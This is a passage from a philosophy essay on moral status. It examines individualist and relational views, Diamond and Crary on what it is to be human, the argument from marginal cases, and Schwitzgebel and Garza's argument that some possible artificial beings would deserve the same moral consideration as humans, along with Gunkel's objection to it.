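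The individualist's answer that relations give *only* agent-relative reasons is therefore false. Delon's examples show that relations can give everyone a reason, as in the case of the squirrel's nuts. The individualist can still give a more modest answer, that relations don't affect how much a being's interests count for a stranger when equal interests are at stake. The case of the two mice supports this answer without assuming it, because someone could still judge that the Martian ought to free the pet.

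In *Moral Individualism, Moral Relationalism, and Obligations to Non‐human Animals*, Todd May thinks that both sides have found a real kind of moral reason, one based on a being's capacities and the other on our relationships with it. He argues that neither kind reduces to the other, and that there is no third kind to which both reduce. If he is right, comparing the capacities of humans and animals, as Rachels did, gives an incomplete account of what we owe them. McMahan could accept much of this, since he recognises reasons that come from relationships. May's claim is about obligations, and people can have different obligations to two beings of equal status.

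### People who turn out to be artificial

Schwitzgebel and Garza hold that only psychological and social properties bear directly on moral status. This psycho-social view allows relationships a larger role than McMahan's view does. On their view, a social relationship can count even if neither party knows about it, as when a father has never heard of his daughter. They also allow that other people's opinions of a being's moral status might affect that status, "though worryingly so".

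Schwitzgebel and Garza's view excludes biology alone as a relevant difference. They consider the views that different species are naturally at war until they make a contract, and that our obligations shrink with distance and end at the boundary of our species. They find the extreme versions odious because they would permit us to torture an intelligent alien. They reply to the milder claim that species matters at least somewhat with a case.

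Suppose artificial people have joined society so smoothly that neither they nor their friends know they are artificial. Some have manufactured brains that work very much like natural ones, and others began life as Odile did. Odile is forty, with a job and two close friends, when a medical test reveals her origin. Schwitzgebel and Garza think it would be cruel to lower her moral status.

The case works well because Odile has the same mind and friends as she had the day before, so anyone who wants to demote her has to say that her origin matters in itself. The example also requires that Odile was built from scratch. Schwitzgebel and Garza have a separate argument in which surgeons replace a person's parts one at a time with artificial parts that work identically, until nothing natural is left. That argument would not trouble Piers, because Nadia would still have human parents if she went through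 the whole process.

Our sympathy for Odile might, however, come partly from her place among us. Imagine a second woman, Vera, with a mind just like Odile's. Vera wakes up today in a warehouse, fully grown and with false memories, like the manufactured people in the film *Blade Runner*. She has no friends, family or citizenship. McMahan would have to say that she and Odile have the same moral status, because they have the same capacities. Schwitzgebel and Garza leave open whether Odile's social ties give her a higher status. McMahan's individualism rules that out, so their view is different from his. They would still give Vera a great deal of consideration, because they think that a mind like ours warrants it regardless of relationships.

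The psycho-social view also excludes less than it seems to. It covers psychological facts about what could have been, so it can accommodate Kagan's modal persons. It counts parenthood as a social relationship, so Scanlon could claim that being "of human born" is a social property. Schwitzgebel and Garza concede that Odile would differ from her neighbours in some social properties, including facts about who created her. They judge that such a difference doesn't matter, but the support for this judgment comes from the case of Odile, not from the definition of "social".

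### Which views threaten premise 2?

All the views in this section are compatible with premise 1, but they differ on whether an artificial being could match a human being in every relevant respect.

| Proposed difference | Could an artificial being match a human in this respect? |
|---|---|
| Belonging to a rational kind (Finnis, Scanlon) | Yes, if artificial beings can form such a kind |
| Human ancestry, as a reason for everyone (Piers) | No |
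| Shared humanity, as a special relation (Scanlon, Williams) | Perhaps not, but the relation gives only agent-relative reasons |
| Being a person, or someone who could have been one (Kagan) | Yes |
| Relations that a being can have with us (Anderson) | Yes, if it could live at peace with us |
| Vulnerability and close relationships (Delon) | Yes |
| Psychological and social properties (Schwitzgebel and Garza) | Yes, if facts about who created it are irrelevant |

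Finnis's definition of a person does not mention *Homo sapiens*. If engineers built a line of robots that normally reasoned as we do, the robots would belong to a kind with a rational nature. Even a faulty one that never reasoned would have the same claim as a baby with anencephaly. A rational robot from a line that normally couldn't reason would be in the Superchimp's position, but premise 2 requires only one possible being that matches us, and that being could come from the line that normally reasons.

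Requiring a soul for moral status would not clearly rule out artificial beings. Schwitzgebel and Garza argue that if some natural process gives us souls, it might give them to artificial beings too. If God has to provide each soul, a god who cared enough to give us ours might also give one to the right sort of machine.

Anderson's conditions would exclude some artificial beings that Kagan's would include. On her view, a machine would have a weak claim on us, however intelligent it was, if its aims conflicted with ours as a rat's do and it could not adjust them. A machine that could negotiate and keep agreements would meet her conditions better than most animals do.

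Premise 2 is false if human ancestry gives everyone, including Martians, a reason to rank humans higher. Piers believes it does, but the arguments from kinds and from special relations don't support this view. The argument from kinds relies on a rational nature that other beings could share, and a special relation gives reasons only to those who are in it.

Williams's loyalty to humanity could therefore survive even if the no-relevant-difference argument is sound. If Nadia and Odile were both drowning, that loyalty might permit us to save Nadia first, as a mother may save her own son before the boy next door. But a mother may not take the other boy's kidney for her son, and we could not take Odile's for Nadia.

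## Does moral regard rest on a being's properties at all?

Finnis, Kagan and Anderson disagree about what gives a being its claim on us. Several followers of Ludwig Wittgenstein think it is a mistake to look for such a thing. In his later work, Wittgenstein argued that we can't understand a word apart from its place in the lives of the people who use it, and these philosophers apply this to the words "human being" and "animal". They think our ways of treating people and animals are part of how we came to have the ideas of a person and an animal at all, and they deny that we first establish which capacities a creature has and then work out how to treat it. This might threaten premise 1 as well as individualism, since both lead us to look for differences.

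### Why we don't eat our dead

The American philosopher Cora Diamond (1978), in *Eating Meat and Eating People*, writes as a vegetarian who finds the usual arguments for vegetarianism obtuse. Singer and Regan ask why we refuse to kill people for food, even people with very limited minds, when we readily kill animals with similar capacities. Diamond starts instead from the fact that we don't eat our amputated limbs or people who have died in car accidents, though nobody would have to kill those people and their flesh might be first-rate.

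The wrongness of killing can't explain why we don't eat our dead, because they are already dead. A dead person's relatives would be distressed, but Diamond points out that this would be *because of* what it is to eat a dead person, so their distress isn't the basic explanation. Someone who objects to meat only because animals suffer and die for it has no reason to refuse a cow that lightning has killed. If he also thinks that eating meat is morally like eating human flesh, he ought to say that only squeamishness stops us from eating our dead.

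Diamond explains why we don't eat people by saying that a person is not something to eat. She does not mean that people have some property that makes them unsuitable as food. In her view, refusing to eat one another, like naming children and burying the dead, is one of the practices through which we learn what a human being is. We learn the difference between people and animals partly by sitting at a table where we eat animals. She thinks that having duties to human beings is another of these practices. It is "not justified by what human beings are" but helps to form our idea of what they are.

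One of Diamond's examples is Gradgrind, who runs a school in Dickens's *Hard Times* and calls a pupil "Girl number twenty". If he cheated the girl out of an inheritance, he would deprive her of something she had a right to. Taking away her name is different, because it treats her as the kind of thing that people number. She thinks the words "morally wrong" fit the first case better than the second. We use them most naturally once we know what kind of being we are dealing with, and giving someone a name is one way we show that we know.

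Pets have part of this standing too. A pet has a name, lives in the house and hears a lot of conversation, and people who ate their pets would not have pets in our sense of the word. But a pet rabbit has the same capacities as a farmed rabbit, and Diamond denies that a pet's nature obliges us to treat it as we do.

If she is right, Rachels's use of Darwin doesn't undermine the idea it is aimed at. She distinguishes the *differences* between people and animals, which scientists can study, from *the difference*, an idea that shapes human life. Research on Washoe, a chimpanzee who learned some sign language, may show that the differences are less sharp than we thought. But people formed the idea of the difference while knowing how similar animals are to us, so more evidence of similarity doesn't refute it.

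### Slaves, corpses and bad practices

Diamond sees that her argument might seem to justify slavery, because a child in a slave society learns what slaves and masters are by watching how people treat them. She answers by imagining a hard-headed slaveholder whose neighbour frees his slaves on his deathbed. The slaveholder thinks his neighbour foolish, but would have thought him mad for freeing his cows. So even the slaveholder recognises that slaves are people, and withholds from them some of what that recognition normally involves. George Orwell found something similar in the Spanish Civil War, when he could not bring himself to shoot at an enemy soldier who was running along a trench holding up his trousers, because he now saw the man as a fellow creature rather than a "Fascist".

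This is a good reply where people show such signs of recognition, but some may show none. McMahan observes that many earlier societies saw no more reason to respect the corpses of foreign tribes than those of animals. If their practices formed their idea of a human being, Diamond needs a way to say that the idea was too narrow without pointing to the foreigners' capacities. She mentions soldiers who dance on enemy corpses, and argues that they do so because they know how one ought to treat a human body. That explains desecration well, but not the indifference of a tribe that leaves foreign bodies by the road.

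McMahan also questions how much our customs about the dead can prove. He would not eat his own dog if it died naturally, because he thinks this would fail to respect the dog. But if a lunatic threatened to kill the dog unless he ate a piece of a human corpse, he would try to do so, though with the utmost repugnance, and he thinks this would be right. He suspects that if eating a small part of a corpse made people live much longer, we would soon mind it no more than organ transplants.

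McMahan borrows another case from Rachels, who took it from the Greek historian Herodotus. The Callatians ate their dead fathers, the Greeks burned theirs, and each people was horrified by the other's custom. Eating the dead can therefore be a way of honouring them. McMahan concedes that this may not damage Diamond's argument much, since both peoples respected their own dead but not the corpses of animals. But he doubts that our present boundary is any more reliable than the older ones. We hold a funeral for a premature baby who dies a day after birth, but usually discard a miscarried foetus that may be older and more developed.

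McMahan says that even if our concept of a human being contains a moral view, we got that concept from our ancestors and could replace it with a better one. Diamond would probably reply that we'd have nothing left to improve it with. She thinks that if people came to regard themselves as merely one species of animal among others, no appeal to them to prevent suffering could succeed, because animals don't have obligations. This doesn't seem to follow, because a woman can believe that she is an animal and also an unusual one, able to ask what she owes to others. That ability would explain why she has obligations when a hen has none.

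### Animals as fellow creatures

Diamond does think we have reason to treat animals better. We can see an animal as a fellow creature, which means extending to it ways of thinking that we learned with people, such as seeking its company, pitying it, or giving it a fair chance when we hunt it. "Fellow creature" here is not a biological classification. Many people who think this way still eat meat, but they can't treat an animal as merely a stage in the production of meat.

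Diamond quotes a poem by Jane Legge from a vegetarian magazine, about children who learn to be kind to dogs while eating "filthy hogs", and to kiss the hamster but skin the mink. The poem is for readers who already feed birds in winter and stop their children from pulling the cat's tail, and it makes them uncomfortable about the rest of what they do without arguing that animals deserve kindness. She admits that it would have no effect on someone without such feelings. She thinks Singer's approach has the same limitation, because his principle of equality is supposed to give reasons to anyone, even a Martian, but would not move an unsympathetic Martian.

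McMahan asks why our feeling for animals has to be an extension of our feeling for people. We could care about both because both have lives that matter to them and both will die. Diamond's essay doesn't rule this out. She shows that children often learn kindness to animals by analogy with kindness to people, but learning one thing before another doesn't show that the second depends on the first.

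Diamond denies that we can point at a thing and say that, whatever it is, it can suffer and so we ought not to make it suffer. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, whose doubt was more basic, found this denial so obviously false that he thought she couldn't mean it. She says she is not trying to answer him. Most readers will side with Bennett, since a hiker who hears something whimpering in a trap has a reason to help before he knows what it is. Diamond's best reply would be that "whimpering" is already a word for the cry of a fellow creature and not a neutral description of a sound. Crary later built an argument on this idea.

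### A shared human life

In *Fearful Thoughts*, a review of McMahan's *The Ethics of Killing*, Mulhall (2002) objects to the order of McMahan's argument. McMahan first asks what a person is, as a morally neutral question, and then draws conclusions about killing. Mulhall thinks "person" is an ethical notion from the start, because it gets its sense from the lives that flesh-and-blood people lead together.

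McMahan imagines a dog with human intelligence, a counterpart to the Superchimp, and puts aside the problems it would face as a freak without an acceptable mate. "Easy for us to do; not so easy for the dog," Mulhall comments. He asks what friendship, family or gossip would be possible for such an animal, and what we would mean by calling it a person if none were, though he does not go so far as to say that we would mean nothing.

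According to Mulhall, we treat babies and people with severe disabilities as fully human because they are our fellow human beings, not because we imagine that they have capacities they lack. They will share our common life, have already shared it, or cannot share it because of a misfortune that could have happened to any of us.

McMahan's main reply is that people with the most severe cognitive impairments don't share our language or culture any more than animals do. If a minimal kind of sharing is enough, some animals share more than these people do. A guide dog, for example, takes part in human society more fully than a person who can't respond to anyone. McMahan cites George Pitcher's memoir about two stray dogs that Pitcher and his partner took in and came to regard as "surrogate children".

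Mulhall's clause about misfortune is meant to cover these people. McMahan answers that if someone is our fellow because they share our life, it shouldn't matter why a being can't share it. He adds that he could never have had sickle-cell anaemia, because he could not have had parents of a different race. People with that disease would therefore seem to have a weaker claim on him by Mulhall's standard. This second point takes Mulhall too literally, since anyone can fall ill, even if not with every illness. The first is harder to answer, because Mulhall has to explain why being shut out of a shared life by bad luck should count as a way of belonging to it.

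He might say that these people belong because the rest of us include them. But McMahan notes that in the fairly recent past society hid many of them away in dismal institutions, and nobody should say that their moral status was lower then. If they were already our fellows and society failed them, something other than its practices made them our fellows. Perhaps it was being born to human parents, which would bring us back to Scanlon's view.

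The Australian philosopher Raimond Gaita takes a similar view in *The Philosopher's Dog*, which he dedicated to Diamond. McMahan quotes him as holding that every human being is precious and irreplaceable, whatever their distinctive characteristics. Gaita thinks animals have this individuality to a lesser degree, and insects don't have it at all. He says that our rationality and interests can't explain what it means to wrong one another. Yet he also says that cruelty to animals doesn't wrong them as it would wrong a human being, partly because they almost entirely lack these properties. McMahan finds it baffling that Gaita says both.

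Near the end of the book, Gaita describes the idea of individuality underlying our ethics as "groundless, formed from our attachments, justified neither by reason nor merit". McMahan wonders whether anything we came to love would then become precious. He gives the example of a man who loves his pet snail, and argues that it would be irrational to make great sacrifices for a creature with so little mind. The example is a fair challenge to the view that love alone could give a being its importance.

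### Crary on seeing minds

Crary supports Diamond's conclusions with a theory of how we recognise minds. She thinks individualists assume that we can first find out, from a morally neutral standpoint, whether a creature is human or an animal and what it can feel and do, and only then ask what this implies about how we should treat it. She argues that the first step is never morally neutral.

Crary begins her argument by asking whether we can imagine that the woman in the next office, who is reading a book and breathing regularly, is in excruciating pain and making no particular effort to hide it. She thinks we can't, because a sensation that gave someone no urge to cringe or cry out would have nothing awful about it, and we wouldn't recognise it as pain. People sometimes conceal pain, but then they are holding back such an urge. Crary concludes that states of mind have a necessary connection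 with ways of behaving.

She then considers how we describe this behaviour. We see a person grimace and hear her groan, rather than inferring that she is suffering from movements of her face and throat. Children learn these words as adults comfort them and teach them how to respond when others are hurt. To understand what a groan is, a child has to grasp that it calls for some response. So recognising another person's pain already takes some sense of what matters in a life like hers. Crary calls this an ethical orientation, citing Wittgenstein's phrase "an attitude towards a soul". Someone with this orientation can still see that another person is in pain and walk past.

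A critic might say that anyone who needs a moral outlook to see something is only projecting her values. Crary answers that this objection assumes we see the world accurately only if we remove everything that depends on our own responses. She argues that nobody has a clear idea of what that would involve. Even plain perception depends partly on us, for example, because what we see can support our beliefs only if concepts already shape it. She therefore thinks that some things may really call for a response, though we can be mistaken about which.

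The last step extends the argument to people who lack the capacities that individualists care about. Crary thinks our ethical orientation is justified by what it lets us see. Someone who looks at a severely impaired man as a less fortunate fellow can see a loss in his vacant expression that a neutral observer would miss. Someone who looks at a corpse in this way can see why disfiguring it would be wrong, even if nobody would ever be upset. She concludes that recognising a creature as a human being "by itself gives us reasons" to respond to it in particular ways.

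Crary argues in the same way that recognising a creature as an animal is also morally significant. She says we can't imagine that a dog lying at her feet and breathing gently is in agony, and that we learn what a dog's whimper is by learning to care about it. In her view, a brain-damaged dog merits pity for what it has lost, and a driver may have reason to steer around the body of an animal killed by another car. Her conclusion does not place human beings above animals, and she offers it as a better defence of animals than individualists have given.

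The Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard also thinks that to recognise an animal is to see it as meriting respect. But she treats this as a practical attitude we adopt towards a world of neutral facts, whereas Crary thinks we find the value in the animals themselves. In *Animals*, a later and shorter essay, Crary says that individualists and Kantians like Korsgaard both see nature as free of value. On that view, we would not need moral imagination to see what an animal's life is really like, but Crary thinks we do.

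The account of pain is attractive, but an individualist could accept all of it. A piano tuner needs a trained ear to hear that a string is flat, but the string is flat because of its tension. Similarly, we may need a moral education to recognise pain, but the pain itself gives us a reason to help. If so, the creature's claim on us still rests on its capacity for pain, as Singer says.

The case for impaired people and the dead therefore depends on the last step, where Crary relies on our agreeing that a loss is visible. McMahan asked what a severely impaired human being has, other than biology, that his dog lacks, and said that he didn't have the imagination to see it. Crary replies that he gave up too early and that his own ways of talking about people contain the beginnings of an answer. She also says that individualists would have to show that what she sees is an illusion. That seems to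 put too much of the burden on them, because when two careful observers look at the same face and only one sees a claim on us in it, both should explain the disagreement.

### Pigs and members of the family

The same approach suggests a criticism of May's view that moral reasons come from both capacities and relationships. That view seems to support the unease of the dog owner who eats pigs. Her relationship with her own dog gives her a reason not to eat him, but it doesn't explain why she wouldn't eat a dog she doesn't know, which has no greater capacity to suffer than a pig.

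A critic can object that May's two kinds of reason leave out much of what people find relevant. From stories, pictures and household customs, we have got the idea of an animal that could be one of the family. Dogs and cats, even strays, fit this idea, but most people have never thought of pigs this way. Treating dogs and pigs differently would then be consistent, because a possible member of the family is not something to eat.

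But the idea has conditions, and pigs may meet them. They are intelligent and affectionate, and people who keep them grow fond of them. Pigs are too big for many homes, but so are Great Danes. If so, people who eat pigs and cherish dogs are inconsistent by the standard of an idea they already use. The criticism of May changes which comparisons are relevant and how we find them, but it still requires us to treat like cases alike.

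### Do these critics deny premise 1?

Diamond, Mulhall, Gaita and Crary all wrote before Schwitzgebel and Garza stated their premise, so we have to infer their response. They may regard being human, in a sense richer than the biological one, as itself a relevant difference. Gleeson (2008), in *Eating Meat and Reading Diamond*, comes close to this when he uses Diamond's essay to argue against the view that being human plays no important role in moral thinking. On this reading, a child and a puppy differ in status because the child is human, which is consistent with premise 1.

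On another reading, they reject the demand to justify our regard for people by citing differences. Premise 1 might still be true, but nobody could use it to test whether someone's moral regard was justified.

Mulhall's text supports the first reading. He says that we treat people with severe disabilities as human *because* they are fellow human beings, and he then explains what makes them so. McMahan may be right that the explanation fails, but Mulhall is trying to state a relevant difference.

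Crary also fits the first reading better, since she says that being human gives us reasons. But she thinks that to see a creature as human is already to see it as meriting certain treatment, and if being human simply *meant* having a certain moral status, it could not ground that status. The word "cruel" shows how she can answer this problem. To call a joke cruel is already to criticise it, yet the joke may be wrong because it is cruel. Crary can likewise say that being human grounds a person's claims, although nobody without moral understanding could see what being human is. She refuses to look for a neutral characteristic that all humans have and all animals lack, but this is compatible with Premise 1, which never required relevant differences to be neutral.

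The second reading suits Diamond. She calls discussions of what grounds human rights "beside the point", and in a later essay that McMahan quotes, she writes of our solidarity with severely impaired people that "there is no need to find such a ground". She is talking there about what we need in order to justify our concern. She doesn't claim that two beings could be alike in every relevant way and still differ in what we owe them. None of her examples involves two such beings, since the child and the puppy differ in their place in human life, as do the pet rabbit and the one on the farm. Gleeson is right that being human matters in her essay, but he describes its role there, not a justification she offers.

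Gaita comes closest to denying premise 1, because if nothing grounds a human being's preciousness, nothing grounds the difference in status between a human being and an insect. But in the sentence McMahan quotes, Gaita applies "groundless" to a *conception* of individuality. He may mean only that we have no argument for thinking of people in this way, not that people and insects differ in status for no reason. His remarks about what animals lack support this milder interpretation.

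The texts don't contain a clear denial of premise 1, but Diamond's essay is a serious objection to the Difference Test. Parents who bury a two-day-old child but would not hold a funeral for a puppy may be unable to name any capacity that justifies the difference. Under the test, this leaves them open to suspicion of chauvinism. Diamond would say that they never needed to name one.

Diamond still compares cases. Legge's poem embarrasses people who kiss the hamster and skin the mink, which works only if the two animals are alike in whatever makes the children kind to the hamster. Diamond denies that such comparisons must have force for everyone, including a Martian with no sympathy for any creature. She is probably right that no argument would move him, but premise 1 is about what justifies a difference in status, and a justification can be sound even if someone is indifferent to it.

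## Does the argument threaten the status of some human beings?

A reader embarrassed by Legge's poem can become consistent either by no longer skinning mink or by no longer kissing the hamster. Premise 1 leaves the same choice open. If she ranks A above B but finds no relevant difference in A's favour, she can raise B to A's level (levelling up) or lower A to B's (levelling down). People who argue for animals or artificial beings hope that she will level up, but she might instead decide that some human beings matter less than she had thought.

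### The infant and the chimpanzee

Tay-Sachs disease is an inherited disorder that destroys nerve cells in the brain and usually kills in early childhood. An infant who has it will never have what Rachels called a biographical life, roughly a life of plans, memories and relationships. Many people think we should still treat this infant's life with more respect than that of an intelligent, sensitive chimpanzee. In a passage that McMahan quotes, Rachels says that moral individualism implies they are mistaken.

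Three judgments conflict here:

- The infant has the same moral status as Nadia, an ordinary woman.
- The chimpanzee has a lower moral status than Nadia.
- No relevant difference between the infant and the chimpanzee favours the infant.

Together, the judgments about status imply that the infant has a higher moral status than the chimpanzee. If premise 1 is true, that requires a relevant difference in the infant's favour, so at least one of the three judgments is false.

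Individualists use such cases to argue for animals. They reason that because we would never let researchers use the infant in the fatal medical experiment Rachels described, we shouldn't let them use the chimpanzee either. Philosophers usually call this the argument from marginal cases, a name Crary rejects because these people are full-fledged human beings. But someone who believes that we *may* use the chimpanzee can reason the same way to the conclusion that we may use the infant.

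McMahan thinks that animals have a higher moral status than we have supposed, and that human beings with the most severe cognitive impairments have a lower one. In *Challenges to Human Equality*, McMahan (2008) uses the term "separation problem" for the task of finding a morally significant difference between all human beings and all other animals, which he believes nobody can solve. Any threshold of psychological capacity will leave some human beings below it and may put some animals above it. Singer (2009), in *Speciesism and moral status*, likewise proposes replacing the belief that all human lives have equal value with a graduated view that covers both humans and animals.

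Neither of them has to conclude that we may experiment on impaired infants. As Curtis and Vehmas (2016) point out in *A Moorean Argument for the Full Moral Status*, individualists are committed only to the claim that if we may farm an animal for its meat, then we may farm a human being whose mind is similar in the relevant respects. An individualist can deny that we may farm the animal, but he still has to say that farming the human being would be no worse. Curtis and Vehmas ask us to imagine finding human steaks beside the other meat in a supermarket. Almost everyone would be horrified, and equally so whether the meat came from an ordinary adult or from someone with a profound intellectual disability.

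Regan tried to avoid this result. According to Crary, he stipulated that severely impaired human beings have inherent value even though they lack the capacities on which he otherwise bases it. She thinks this hides a flaw in his theory without correcting it. The stipulation also seems to conflict with premise 1, unless he would extend it to an animal with equally limited capacities or could identify a relevant difference between the two.

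### Crary's reversal

Crary's objection about people with Alzheimer's disease reverses this argument, because she treats what individualism implies about impaired people as proof that it is false. She says that individualists' wish to improve the treatment of animals rather than worsen that of people doesn't answer her objection, since their view still has the implication.

One of Crary's examples, taken from Diamond, concerns parents who find their child ridiculing a cognitively impaired man in ways he can't understand. The parents are especially outraged, and Crary thinks individualists can't acknowledge that this response is just. Her conclusion seems hasty, because parents may also be especially angry when a child torments a kitten. They may think it cowardly to pick on a creature that can't defend itself, without thinking that the kitten has a higher moral status than a dog that could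 bite back. The supermarket example is a harder case for individualists, because nobody in it is being cowardly and many people would still think one kind of meat far worse than the other.

According to Crary, Singer replies that ordinary moral judgments have no authority to refute a theory, because if we fitted our theories to them, we could never criticise the prejudices we inherited. Singer thinks a moral judgment is objective only if it conforms to a self-evident axiom, in his case a utilitarian one. In 1980 he wrote that we should reason from sound theories to practical judgments, not the other way round.

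Crary answers that many philosophers regard ordinary moral judgment as a way of knowing things. She thinks our judgments about impaired people should count decisively against individualism unless Singer has some further reason to distrust those judgments.

Singer could say that a general axiom is less likely than a judgment about a particular case to reflect our upbringing or loyalty to our own group. That may be true, but people often accept a general principle because they haven't noticed what follows from it, and they usually find out by trying it on cases. Singer also couldn't use the judgment that we may not experiment on the infant to protect the chimpanzee, because if ordinary judgments have no authority, neither does that one. He would have to argue directly from his axiom that equal suffering counts equally. He would be content to do so, but then the argument from impaired human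 beings can persuade only people who, unlike him, trust ordinary judgments.

### Confidence in a case against confidence in a theory

Curtis and Vehmas offer a more careful version of the reversal. They believe that all human beings have an equal status, higher than that of any other animal. They admit that they can't fully explain why, and that the most satisfying theory they know implies that they are wrong.

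Curtis and Vehmas follow the English philosopher G. E. Moore, who held up his hands as proof that there is a world outside the mind. On one interpretation, Moore argued that he was more certain that he knew he had hands than he was of any premise in a sceptic's argument to the contrary, so he could reject the argument without finding the mistake in it. Curtis and Vehmas are likewise more confident in human equality than in the claim that only intrinsic psychological properties can confer status, so they reject that claim.

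A. J. Roberts objected that someone could defend a belief in ghosts in this way, regardless of the findings of optics and psychology. In *The Moorean Argument for the Full Moral Status*, Curtis and Vehmas reply that their strategy works only against philosophical theories, and that empirical findings about why people hold a belief could still undermine that belief. They add that the strategy only defends their own belief against attacks and gives it no new support.

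This concession may be more serious than they allow, because human beings have an obvious motive for ranking themselves above other animals. But the suspicion of bias applies much less to the other part of the belief they defend, that people with profound disabilities are our equals. Most people gain nothing by regarding them as equals, and societies have often found it convenient not to. So it is reasonable to be very sure that the infant is Nadia's equal and much less sure that the chimpanzee is not.

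In the Blog of the APA's *Can Critiques of ‘Speciesism’ be Disentangled from Ableism?* (2022), Katharine Wolfe quotes the American philosopher Eva Kittay, who makes the related point that being human is a *sufficient* but not a necessary condition for equal moral worth. The claim that all human beings are equal therefore implies nothing about the worth of other creatures. Someone who agrees with Kittay can, like Crary, defend the infant's moral status without lowering the chimpanzee's.

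### Kittay on the comparison

Kittay also doubts that the comparison between impaired people and animals is accurate. Her daughter Sesha can't speak and has very significant cognitive disabilities. In a manuscript that McMahan cites, Kittay speculates that we can't say with any certainty of any human being that they have the cognitive capacities of an animal.

McMahan answers that babies with anencephaly lack the capacity for consciousness, while most people have capacities beyond those of any ape. Our capacities depend on the structure of our brains, so it would be surprising if no human brain ever developed to some point in between. He is probably right about human beings in general, but this doesn't establish where a particular person falls. Wolfe argues that people who assess the abilities of someone with a disability often know very little about them. Poor care and a lack of suitable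 support can hide abilities, and some abilities, such as friendship, need another person who responds.

A reader commenting on Wolfe's article objects that Singer could accept Wolfe's points and conclude only that fewer people lack the capacities needed for full moral worth than he thought. If a being knew everyone's abilities perfectly and still judged that some human beings lacked those capacities, it would not be underestimating anyone. If it was wrong, it would be wrong about which properties matter.

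Kittay's factual challenge therefore can't refute individualism, but it is a strong reason not to act on a judgment that lowers someone's moral status, because if the judgment is mistaken, a person suffers a grave wrong. Mistakenly raising a chimpanzee's status would usually do less harm, although people could die if it stopped useful medical research.

Kittay's deeper disagreement with Singer is about his demand for a relevant individual capacity. In a 2008 debate, Singer asked her which individual capacities gave her daughter, Sesha, a moral importance equal to other people's, in effect applying the Difference Test to Sesha. In a later exchange with both of them, Crary agrees with Kittay that Singer was looking "in the wrong place". Kittay's own view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Cognitive Disability and Moral Status*, is that moral status arises from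 a person's place in a network of social relationships, which doesn't require ongoing dealings between conscious individuals. The *Notes* object that she doesn't explain where this network ends. Still, a place in such a network would be a relevant difference, so her answer is compatible with premise 1.

Crary also urges caution because the Nazis compared psychiatric patients to animals in propaganda that they used to justify murdering 200,000 of them. Singer has replied to such criticism that he doesn't mean the comparison as an insult, since he thinks animals matter. Kittay answers that the speaker's regard for animals makes little difference when people have a history of using such comparisons to denigrate a group. This history shows how readily people have used the comparisons to justify treating some humans worse, though it doesn't show that the comparison is false.

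### Gunkel's version with robots

David Gunkel, who writes about the philosophy of technology, raises the same worry about Schwitzgebel and Garza's argument in *Person, Thing, Robot* (2023). He keeps both of their premises but replaces their conclusion with the claim that there are possible human beings who, like AI systems, do not deserve moral consideration. He says the argument assumes so little about what gives a being its status that people could use it "just as easily" to dehumanise others as to extend rights to robots.

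Gunkel's conclusion doesn't follow from the two premises alone. They imply that a human being and a relevantly similar robot have the same status, but not what that status is. He also needs the claim that the robot deserves no consideration, which he assumes when he writes "like AI systems". Schwitzgebel and Garza need a further claim too, that human beings do deserve consideration. So the dispute is about which of these two claims we have more reason to believe.

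Schwitzgebel replied in October 2023 that the two conclusions are not equally easy to believe. Suppose we know that if anyone stole the cookies, it was Cookie Monster. If we are sure that someone stole them, we should conclude that he did. But if we have watched him all day and know that he is innocent, we should conclude that nobody stole them. Which conclusion we should draw depends on what else we know. Few things in ethics are more secure than the claim that at least some human beings deserve substantial consideration. We should therefore "level up" and accept that some possible robots would deserve rights, unless we are even more certain that none would.

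Suppose that Ines is 99 per cent confident that Hana, an ordinary human being, has full moral status. She is 70 per cent confident that Y, a possible robot, does not, and she formed the two opinions independently. She then becomes convinced that Hana and Y don't differ in any relevant respect. If she accepts premise 1, only two possibilities remain:

- Both have full status: 0.99 × 0.30 = 0.297
- Neither has it: 0.01 × 0.70 = 0.007

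It is about 42 times as likely that both have full status as that neither does, so Ines should be about 98 per cent confident that both have it. Her confidence in Hana's status has dropped by about one percentage point, while her confidence in Y's has risen from 30 per cent to 98. The two possibilities would be equally likely only if she had started 99 per cent confident that Y lacked full status, which agrees with Schwitzgebel's condition.

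The same calculation shows that Gunkel's worry has some basis. Suppose Conrad is only 60 per cent confident that the members of some minority have full moral status, and 95 per cent confident that robots do not. If someone persuades him that these people are like robots in every relevant respect, his confidence in their status should fall from 60 per cent to about 7 per cent.

Schwitzgebel concedes that people could abuse the principle in this way and thanks Gunkel for pointing it out. He compares this to a misuse of the Golden Rule, in which a man who wants to punch someone infers that he ought to punch himself. The fault would lie with the man, not the rule. Schwitzgebel expects such abuse to be rare because people who want to deny rights to others usually have different motives, and a comparison with robots would be an afterthought. The history that Crary describes makes this less reassuring,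 since even an afterthought can help people justify what they already want to do.

Conrad also makes a mistake that premise 1 didn't cause. The robots he is sure about are presumably the ones he has seen, and no human being is like those in every relevant respect. He isn't entitled to 95 per cent confidence about a robot that thinks and feels as people do. Gunkel's argument is persuasive largely because readers make the same mistake. The AI systems that most of them would confidently exclude are not the ones that premise 2 describes.

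### Which belief should give way?

Suppose Ines is no longer certain that Y and Hana are relevantly alike, but begins 80 per cent confident of it, still independently of her other opinions. She then notices that premise 1 can't be true if they are relevantly alike but differ in status. If she rules out that combination and keeps the relative likelihoods of the remaining possibilities the same, her opinions change as follows.

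| Judgment | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hana has full moral status | 99% | 98% |
| Y lacks full moral status | 70% | 33% |
| Hana and Y do not differ in any relevant respect | 80% | 55% |

The figures are invented, and real opinions are seldom independent. But they illustrate how doubt falls mainly on the judgments that were least secure. Ines may reasonably become less sure that Y is like Hana, which is a doubt about premise 2, but she has almost no reason to think Hana has a lower moral status.

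The judgment that no relevant difference favours the infant over the chimpanzee combines a factual claim about what each can feel and do with the individualist's claim that only such characteristics count. Kittay's doubts about the comparison have little force here, because an infant in the late stages of Tay-Sachs disease has very few capacities. The individualist's claim is much less secure than the factual one. Someone who is surer of the infant's equality than of any theory about what confers moral status should become less confident in individualism, and to that extent Crary's reversal is sound. That person could still accept that psychological capacities are sufficient for a high moral status while denying that they are necessary, as McMahan says most philosophers do.

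She would then have to believe that something else accounts for the infant's status, and the proposed explanations are not strong. Curtis and Vehmas have suggested elsewhere that people with profound disabilities have full status because the rest of us take them into the human community. They admit that this leaves out anyone with such a disability who lives outside that community.

Someone who gave up premise 1 could keep all three judgments. The infant would be Nadia's equal and the chimpanzee would not, though nothing about either of them would explain the difference. Giving up the premise would help Curtis and Vehmas, who admit that they fail the Difference Test, but they don't do so. They are confident that a correct account of the infant's status exists, even though nobody has found it yet.

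## Would denying the first premise make ethics arbitrary?

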